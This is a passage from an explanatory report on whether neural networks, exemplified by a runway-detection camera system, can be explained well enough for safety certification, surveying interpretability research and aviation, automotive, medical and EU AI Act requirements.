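where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ is the new error from describing that layer imperfectly. Suppose K is 2 and δ is 1 per cent of the normal signal. After twelve layers the limit is 4,095 per cent, about 41 times the signal itself. If the twelve errors were independent and no layer magnified them, they would typically add up to about 3.5 per cent. Engineers who observe the smaller figure in tests still cannot use it in a proof unless they know why the errors stay small.

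*Interactions between crosscoder features* also addresses the work of writing a new proof for each network. It shows how a computer could in principle derive the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. On a small language model that writes stories, the possible errors were so large that the proof guaranteed nothing about the whole model, though it did limit the error within individual layers. One cause was that several features usually act on the same neuron at once, and the strongest supplied only about 30 per cent of the total. A training penalty raised this share to 80 per cent but increased the reconstruction error by 20 per cent.

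Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens, because worst-case guarantees are so hard to obtain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output. The method calculates from the weights how the network transforms a whole spread of inputs, which is more efficient than running the network on random samples. The paper also presents what it calls a bold conjecture, that a method of this kind can match any other way of estimating a network's performance if researchers know how training arrived at the weights. If this held for rare failures, engineers could estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by testing. So far, the result covers only average outputs in untrained networks with random weights.

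### What larger explanations leave out

For larger networks, researchers usually begin with a sparse autoencoder and measure how much of the internal activity its features fail to reproduce. They call the remainder dark matter. A larger autoencoder has more features and leaves less out, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the error appears to level off. The best fit had the form

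error = c + a/nᵇ

where n is the number of features and c is a constant that remains however large n becomes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that c comes from extending a curve beyond the sizes anybody has tried, so it does not prove that every method must leave something out. It also warns that researchers use the term "dark matter" for several different quantities, so their figures are not comparable.

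Features can reconstruct each part of a network with low error and still fail to replace those parts in the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (reproducing each part's output) from replacement (putting the simplified parts into the network and getting the same final answers). Replacement is closer to what a certifier needs, because small errors in each part can add up to a different final answer.

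### Why 90 per cent is not enough

The features in the runway study reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation in the patches' lists. This figure is an average over images, so a rare pattern affects it only in proportion to how often the pattern occurs. Suppose that a wet runway under a low sun produces a pattern as strong as all the other activity in a typical patch, but in only one image in a billion. That pattern makes up about a billionth of the total variation. The unexplained tenth could contain a hundred million patterns of this size, and an account of 99.9999 per cent of the variation could still omit every pattern that leads to a crash. The study's test images would almost certainly not include such a scene, so the score would be the same whether or not the network had this weakness.

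To rule out such a failure, engineers would have to limit the effect of the unexplained activity on the worst image, not just measure its average size. The last step of the runway network illustrates how strict that limit would be. This step averages the patch centres, which lie up to 210 pixels apart horizontally, weighting each by its share. If each share is proportional to the exponential of the score, as is usual, and the unexplained activity can raise or lower any score by up to u, the worst case is an image where the weight is split equally between the left and right edges. The unexplained activity can then shift about u/2 of the weight from one edge to the other, moving the corner by about 105u pixels. To keep this error below two pixels, u must be less than about 0.019 in every patch of every image.

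Engineers could relax this limit if they knew more about the mechanism. If they could show that the network always places its weight on patches within 28 pixels of one another, the corner could move by at most 14u, and u could be as large as 0.14. As with the small transformers, the proof would rely partly on a fact about how the network works. But that fact has to hold for every image, and checking it on a sample could again miss a rare case.

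### Features that depend on the random seed

An explanation should at least stay the same when researchers repeat the analysis of an unchanged network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its match in the other autoencoder pointed in roughly the same direction. On part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared. On a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared, and about 35 per cent of the features from one run appeared in none of eight others. Many of these had clear meanings, so an engineer who ran the analysis only once would have missed meaningful features.

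Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the model's internal space. Much of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from dividing the same content in different ways, as the list (3, 4) in the earlier example could be split into one feature or two.

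This is reassuring about the model's ordinary behaviour, but less so about its rare failures. Unstable features were active in 0.18 per cent of positions on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least likely to be shared. The methods therefore tend to agree least about the features for which a test set provides the least evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the importance of features by their average effect, which barely reflects a feature that matters once in a million images.

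Both studies changed the tool but not the network. Retraining the network is a harder test. One explanation held across the 151 small transformers, but the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained behaved differently on pixelated photographs, so no single explanation could correctly predict all 50 networks' answers on those photographs. A maker who retrains a runway network would have to repeat at least part of the analysis.

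### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can also fit the same network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Someone explaining the network has to say which method it uses and which neurons carry it out.

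The researchers first looked for circuits that give the right answer when the rest of the network is switched off, and found 85. They then found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate methods and searching for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each method predicts. They found such neurons for both methods, in 159 different arrangements.

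As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four tasks. These are toy networks, and a large network trained on varied images may have fewer explanations. But a network somewhat larger than these, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

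Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations may not need to be unique if they predict behaviour and help people control it. For safety, all the explanations that fit the evidence need only agree about the dangerous cases. Suppose one explanation is that the runway network finds the near corners from the painted threshold, and another is that it uses the edge of the tarmac. Both may fit every test image, because both cues are usually visible. But they predict different results for a runway with worn paint, so an engineer can photograph one and test which explanation is wrong. Researchers can design tests like this only for rival explanations they have identified. The danger comes from the unidentified ones, because nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network.

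### Impossible, worth pursuing, or unnecessary

Landgrebe (2022) argues in *Certifiable AI* that deep networks cannot be explained. He defines an explanation as an exact or nearly exact causal account of how an input leads to an output, comparable to the few equations that describe electromagnetic fields. A deep network has millions or billions of interacting terms, while people can understand only models with a few variables. He thinks researchers instead offer interpretations, which give people a feeling of understanding but do not reliably predict what the network will do with the next input.

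A large calculation can follow a simple pattern, so the number of terms does not settle whether a network can be explained. Two sentences describe what 8,300 weights do in the number-finding transformers, and a few more describe the 50,000 parameters of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. But Landgrebe requires a nearly exact account, which is hard to reach even for the small transformers. The shortest proofs based on their mechanism guarantee far less accuracy than the networks have. Landgrebe's claim fairly describes present methods on large networks, but he does not prove that better methods must fail.

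Landgrebe would make AI certifiable by combining networks with conventional logic. In his example, an electricity company's software translates a customer's message into logical formulas, and a theorem prover determines whether the customer wants to cancel a contract. If the software cannot translate a message, it passes the message to a person. The final steps are explainable and testable, but Landgrebe acknowledges that the result depends on a correct translation. A landing system already has a conventional final step, the geometry that turns four corners into a position. If the network supplies the wrong corners, the calculated position will be wrong even though the geometry is correct.

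Other researchers still aim for complete accounts. Barez and colleagues call this the ambitious approach and contrast it with a pragmatic one, which focuses on particular safety tasks. Kästner and Crook lean towards the ambitious approach. They want explanations that capture a network's entire functional structure, and they would study the network as biologists study an organism, by dividing it into parts, locating the parts' functions and intervening on them. Completeness matters most for claims that something never happens. Researchers can show that the runway network uses painted markings by finding one feature that does so and testing its effect, but to show that it never uses the colour of the grass, they have to rule out every feature that might.

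Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could check such claims by listing every feature in a model. Their results led them to the more modest view that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. Researchers can use such a set to find a shortcut or suggest a test, but not to show that no other shortcut exists.

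### Choosing a model that people can read

Landgrebe cites Rudin's 2019 paper, as do Kästner and Crook, but Rudin draws a different conclusion from the weakness of explanations. She proposes using models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The explanation is then faithful because it is the model itself. For example, a doctor can read a risk score that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking, and can question each item.

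The proposal is easiest to follow when the inputs already mean something. In the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, an apartment-price formula with two features gave practically the same predictions as one with eight. The experiment also found that an interpretable model can still mislead its users. A camera, however, supplies pixels, which mean little individually. A formula with a readable weight for each of 50,176 pixels would be no more informative than a network, and would probably find runways badly.

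Engineers can look for a compromise by still training the network but making it simpler. Barez and colleagues list methods that train networks to use few features, few non-zero weights or few connections between different parts of the input. Valentin and colleagues simplified only part of their network, putting a simple output head on top of an ordinary transformer.

Simplifying a network can make it less accurate. The two vision transformers in the verification competition, which were kept simple so that their behaviour could be proved, were right only about 60 per cent of the time. Making a network readable may reduce its accuracy by a different amount. In the study of crosscoders, a strong penalty made features act more separately, and the explanation lost half of its original fidelity in one layer, but the model being explained was unaffected. Engineers cannot work out from either figure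 how much accuracy a runway finder would lose if it were readable. To find out, they would have to train a readable network and an ordinary one on the same images and compare their pixel errors in each kind of weather. A somewhat less accurate network might still be safer if its failures were predictable, because pilots could then avoid the conditions that cause them.

### Enough to exclude a hazard

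Many engineers would reply that they have never needed full explanations. Landgrebe himself gives the example of aircraft. Engineers understand a wing's lift without being able to model it exactly, and they make flying safe by specifying the aircraft, testing it and limiting the conditions in which it may fly. To prevent a wing from breaking, they need to know how fast cracks grow and how often to inspect for them, but not the position of every atom in the metal. By this standard, engineers need to know only enough about a network to rule out each hazard on a list.

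This reply makes the task much smaller, but the comparison with a wing has two weaknesses. The forces on a wing usually change gradually, so engineers can infer a good deal about the speeds between two tested speeds. A network's answer may change when a single pixel changes, as the traffic-light example showed. Engineers can also draw on a long history of accidents to list the hazards for wings, but they have no such history for networks, and CLIP's mistakes showed how hard such a list is to write.

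For the runway network, the list might begin as follows.

| Hazard | What engineers would have to know | What they know now |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on textures found only in simulators | Removing the features for those textures hardly moves the corners | The head's estimated reliance on such features, but not the effect of removing them |
| Snow or wear hides the painted threshold | Which features place the near corners, and whether others are enough without the paint | The apparent meaning of some features, but not how they combine |
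| The network locates a parallel runway | How it chooses between two runways in the same image | A coloured block marks the right one, but the analysis left the block out |
| Haze, low sun and a wet surface occur together | How the combination changes the features and the patches' scores | Nothing specific to the combination |
| A cause that nobody has listed | That no unexplained activity can move a corner by more than two pixels | No such limit |

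Engineers could investigate the hazards in the first four rows without a full explanation. For the simulator textures, they would only need to run the removal test. For worn paint, they could edit the threshold out of real photographs, see which features remain active, and suppress those too. Each investigation has a definite end, though its results would apply only to the conditions covered and engineers would have to repeat the work after retraining.

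Only the last row calls for a full explanation, or for something that makes it unnecessary. A monitor with working satellite navigation makes the explanation unnecessary because it can reject a bad position whatever caused the error. If the signals are jammed, engineers need either another independent source of position or a limit on what the unexplained part of the network can do.

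## What current rules and standards ask for

Engineers who investigate the runway network hazard by hazard must still convince an authority that they have done enough. The main rules and standards rely mostly on evidence about the training data, the development process and measured performance, and none requires a full explanation of a network. EASA, the European aviation regulator, comes closer than most to asking what happens inside a network, but it lets the maker choose the method.

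### Process evidence for a trained network

In March 2024 EASA published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which sets out what it expects to ask of applicants. The guidance is not binding, though EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project. A Level 1 system assists a person, while a Level 2 system can decide or act under a person's supervision. For example, a camera system that only shows the pilot where the runway is would be Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft while the pilot supervises would probably be Level 2.

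The guidance centers on learning assurance, a planned process for finding errors in the data and the training as well as in the code. EASA worked out the steps with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera system to detect other aircraft and hoped to get it certified. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which would go roughly as follows for the runway network.

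1. Engineers write the requirements, such as the two-pixel limit, and define the conditions in which the network must meet them.
2. They collect and label separate sets of images for training, for comparing candidate networks and for the final test.
3. They choose the measures of success and the candidate designs, then train the candidates and select one.
4. They run the selected network on the test images and pass its failures on to the people assessing the aircraft's safety.
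5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it is still accurate and fast enough.
6. They verify independently that the data met the requirements and that nobody misused them along the way.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because if engineers trained 50 networks and kept the one with the best score on the test images, part of that score would be luck. Cima and colleagues warn that comparing several networks on the test set can invalidate the claim about new images. Step 5 deals with another weakness of test records, that the version in service may differ from the version tested.

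An engineer could complete all six steps without learning which features the network uses. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network, so it adds explainability objectives.

### What engineers have to explain

EASA separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need at work. The first nine objectives cover explanations for the engineers' group, and the other ten cover explanations for operators.

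| EASA's objectives | What the maker provides | Does it require knowledge of the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and 02 | A list of who needs explanations and what for | No |
| EXP-03 | Methods for explaining the network or its outputs | Possibly, depending on the method |
| EXP-04 to 07 | A confidence figure, and monitors for inputs, outputs and confidence | No |
| EXP-08 and 09 | Records from which people can reconstruct what happened | No |
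| EXP-10 to 16 | Clear, relevant and timely explanations for the operator | Usually not |
| EXP-17 | Assurance that those explanations are valid | Possibly, if they describe how the network reached its output |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Training for operators, and warnings of unsafe conditions | No |

Much of what EASA calls explainability is therefore monitoring and record-keeping. EXP-03 is the objective most likely to lead an engineer to study the mechanism, because the explanations must serve three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting remaining bias, and helping to show that there is no unintended behaviour. Taken literally, the last goal would require a nearly full explanation, but EASA suggests much more modest methods, including heat maps and collections of the images that most strongly activate part of a network. Both of these can mislead. EASA calls the list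 illustrative and expects research to produce better methods.

The guidance also covers networks retrained from someone else's, such as the runway network, which started from DINOv2-S. The maker may reuse existing explanations of the original network but must add to them for the retrained one. EXP-03 applies again when an unchanged network moves to another airport. This makes sense because images of the new airport may activate features that images of the old one did not.

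EASA's recording objective is meant to let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If they also have the exact weights, they can run the network again on the recorded images and examine its features. This could help them find the cause of the failure, which is much easier than ruling out every possible failure in advance.

### What pilots need to know

How much explanation a pilot needs depends on what the system does. EASA asks for nothing beyond the existing cockpit design rules when a system only improves the display of other aircraft. It asks for explanations when a system recommends a diversion airport, because the pilot has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. An aircraft flying unsupervised has no one to read an explanation during the flight, but EASA expects its objectives for explanations to engineers to apply at every level of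 automation.

An explanation has to help its reader judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. It should be brief when the reader has little time, so a pilot seconds from touchdown might see only a warning that the runway position is unreliable. Some explanations have to come before the action. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as explanation, since they can use it to interpret the system's behaviour later.

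A maker would also need to test its explanations on pilots, including when the network is wrong, because even a true explanation can make mistakes harder to notice, as the apartment-price experiment showed. EASA recognises that explanations should not always increase trust, and gives the example of one that warns of a malfunction.

### What "situation representation" means

EASA uses "situation representation" for the machine's equivalent of situation awareness, meaning information about the surroundings, the system and the user, processed to anticipate what will happen next. The term belongs to a section on teamwork between people and AI, where the objectives apply to systems that work with a person towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go. Valentin and colleagues read the objectives on situation representation as a call for evidence about a network's internal features, but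 the text gives this reading little support.

A designer might meet the first of these objectives with a conventional program that tracks the aircraft's position, its fuel and the pilot's recent actions. A network could also find runway corners by a well-understood mechanism without any such representation. The runway study fits much better under EXP-02 and EXP-03, because listing the features a network relies on is one way to look for bias. The mistake doesn't affect the study's measurements, but a maker who cited the wrong objective would be offering evidence for a claim that EASA had not asked about.

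### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that addresses explainability among other subjects. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would classify systems by their authority, then adjust the assurance requirements according to the systems' effect on safety.

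This proposal provides only a general framework. A second proposal is meant to connect that framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but it had not appeared by September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period for the first had closed in March and the comments were awaiting replies. The explainability objectives therefore remained guidance.

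In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third version of its guidance, extending it to more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

EASA (2026) set out its general approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the reliance placed on the system, and the level of explanation to suit the context. It also suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. This suggestion is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's advice on guarding networks. But EASA adds that AI must not lower safety expectations, so the strict limits on catastrophic failures remain.

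### Other standards for aircraft and cars

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance imposes no requirements, including for interpretability. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The FAA intends to gain experience with lower-risk applications first. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA also belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's proposal. This may help keep the two regulators' requirements compatible.

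Both regulators may come to rely on a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its publishers, SAE and EUROCAE, designed it as a process standard for aviation products that contain AI. In March 2024, EASA listed it as unfinished and expected to use it to work out how makers could meet the objectives. If regulators recognise it, it could have much the same role for neural networks as DO-178C has for conventional software.

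For road vehicles, the specification ISO/PAS 8800 and the standard UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, calls for an argument that the remaining risk from a vehicle's AI is acceptable. According to the National Academies, UL 4600 uses safety cases to document an autonomous product's design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. A carmaker could include a study of a network's features as evidence for a particular claim, but neither document requires a full account of how the network works as a general condition of compliance.

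### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. The measures makers must provide depend on the risk and the context.

Article 14 resembles EASA's objectives for pilots more than its objectives for engineers. A maker could often comply by providing clear instructions, warnings, training and a way to switch the system off. The person in charge has to know when to distrust the output, but the article does not require anyone to know which features produced it. If a network misreads wet runways, a warning not to use it in wet conditions might be enough to comply, provided somebody had discovered the problem.

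Article 14 will affect aircraft makers only indirectly. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both laws, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final version had moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

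### An eye test that won approval

A medical example shows what evidence a regulator has accepted as sufficient. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first such system allowed to give a screening result without a doctor also interpreting the images.

The maker tested it in a trial with 900 patients at ten American primary care sites and included 819 of them in the final analysis. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease (87 per cent) and gave the correct result for 556 of the other 621 (90 per cent). It missed about one in eight of the patients with more than mild disease, an error rate far too high for a landing system. But many people with diabetes do not have their eyes examined regularly, and those with a negative result are told to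 return in a year. If the misses were independent from year to year, only about 1.6 per cent of these patients would be missed twice. The true figure is probably higher, because damage that the system cannot recognise one year may look much the same the next.

IDx-DR's designers built in some structure that doctors can follow. The system has separate detectors for signs such as small haemorrhages and combines their findings. But the trial measured whether the final answer was right, not how the detectors worked. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles recommend considering how well people can interpret a model's output when a person uses it. They are not binding, and they do not call for an explanation of how the model produces that output.

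### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Their main reason is that training tends to reduce the average error, so a network can do badly in rare situations and still score well. They recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a separate accuracy target for each.

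They also call for an independent team to write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. If two teams independently list the same important conditions, that is some evidence that the list is good, though both may overlook a condition that nobody in the field has thought of.

The National Academies call for explanations that can reveal shortcuts, as when a network told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. They want engineers to be able to see which regions of an image produced an answer, and to check by changing backgrounds and other details that should not matter. Such explanations show what in the image influenced the output, but not how the network computed it. The National Academies consider current explanation tools and test data inadequate even for this purpose.

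The National Academies' other findings concern what happens after approval. Each component should report how uncertain it is, and the rest of the system should respond, for example by slowing a car when the camera cannot identify an object ahead. A component also needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but engineers cannot confirm before deployment that the unfamiliar examples they tested resemble those that will occur in use. The National Academies therefore expect makers to keep collecting new cases and retraining. This is sensible for open roads, but it conflicts with relying on a long operating record, because the record must start again after each retraining.

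### For and against a duty to explain

None of these texts settles whether lawmakers should also require makers to explain a network before anyone may use it. The main objection to such a requirement is that delaying a useful system causes harm, as Waymo's injury figures have already illustrated for cars. Similarly, requiring an explanation does not help a patient whose eye disease goes unnoticed because the clinic has no screening system. EASA also accepts that some AI systems bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not achieve.

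The harm done by waiting depends on what the system would replace. Human drivers cause many injuries, so delaying a car that is clearly safer would leave many people to be hurt in avoidable crashes. Airliners already land very safely with existing instruments at large airports, so delaying a camera system there by a year would probably lead to few deaths, if any. There is more reason to move quickly for small aircraft at airfields without such equipment. A single rule for all networks would not account for these differences.

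Supporters of a duty can answer that somebody will eventually have to repair the network, and that a diagnosis makes the repair much quicker to check, as the school bus case showed. The difference would be greater for a landing network that is allowed no more than one dangerous error in a million landings. Checking the repair only by counting errors would take about three million landings without a dangerous error, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If engineers knew that the network had mistaken a reflection on wet tarmac for the runway's edge, they could test the repair on thousands of images of such reflections within days, though they would still have to test for new faults.

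A regulator could also approve a network on other evidence and require a diagnosis only after a failure. The operator would have to stop using the network until the maker found the cause, and data recorded under EASA's objectives would help investigators. This would work for a camera system that an airline can switch off and replace with its existing instruments. It is a poor arrangement where the first failure could kill everyone on board, or where an operator has come to depend on the network and has no substitute.

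The effect of a duty would also depend on what counted as an explanation. Makers could comply with unfaithful heat maps if any heat map were enough, and no maker of a large network could give a full explanation at present, so a workable duty would have to be narrower. For instance, a maker might have to show that removing the features for simulator textures hardly changes where the network places the runway corners, and report how often the same method finds shortcuts that researchers have planted in other networks. Regulators could demand more of this evidence where a failure would be catastrophic and no independent monitor could catch it. EASA already expects the application of its explainability objectives to depend on how critical a system is, but under EXP-03 in its 2024 guidance, the maker should identify and document methods without having to achieve a set result with them.
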